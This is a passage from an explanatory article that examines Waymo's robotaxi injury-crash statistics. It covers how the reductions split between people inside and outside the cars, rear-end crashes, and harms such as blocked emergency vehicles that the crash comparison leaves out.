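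The separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists give no sign that the cars protect their passengers at other people's expense, since all three groups had at least 82% fewer injury crashes. Rear-end crashes fell much less and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The table does not show which vehicle ran into which, so it leaves open whether Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

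Koopman points out that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, which leaves fewer people in the car to be hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. This is a good answer about the total benefit, but it doesn't show how that benefit is split between people inside and outside the car, because each crash counts once, by its worst injury, whoever suffered it.

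The comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. It counts a crash in which another vehicle runs into a stalled robotaxi and somebody is hurt, but it leaves out a patient who gets worse in an ambulance stuck behind one and a child who has to wait for a car that should have stopped. It also leaves out the time firefighters and police officers spend moving the cars, which Smith describes as a subsidy from the public to the companies. A city that wants to know how a fleet affects these people has to record blocked emergency vehicles, retrievals and school-bus violations separately, and San Francisco had to hold a hearing to get some of those numbers.
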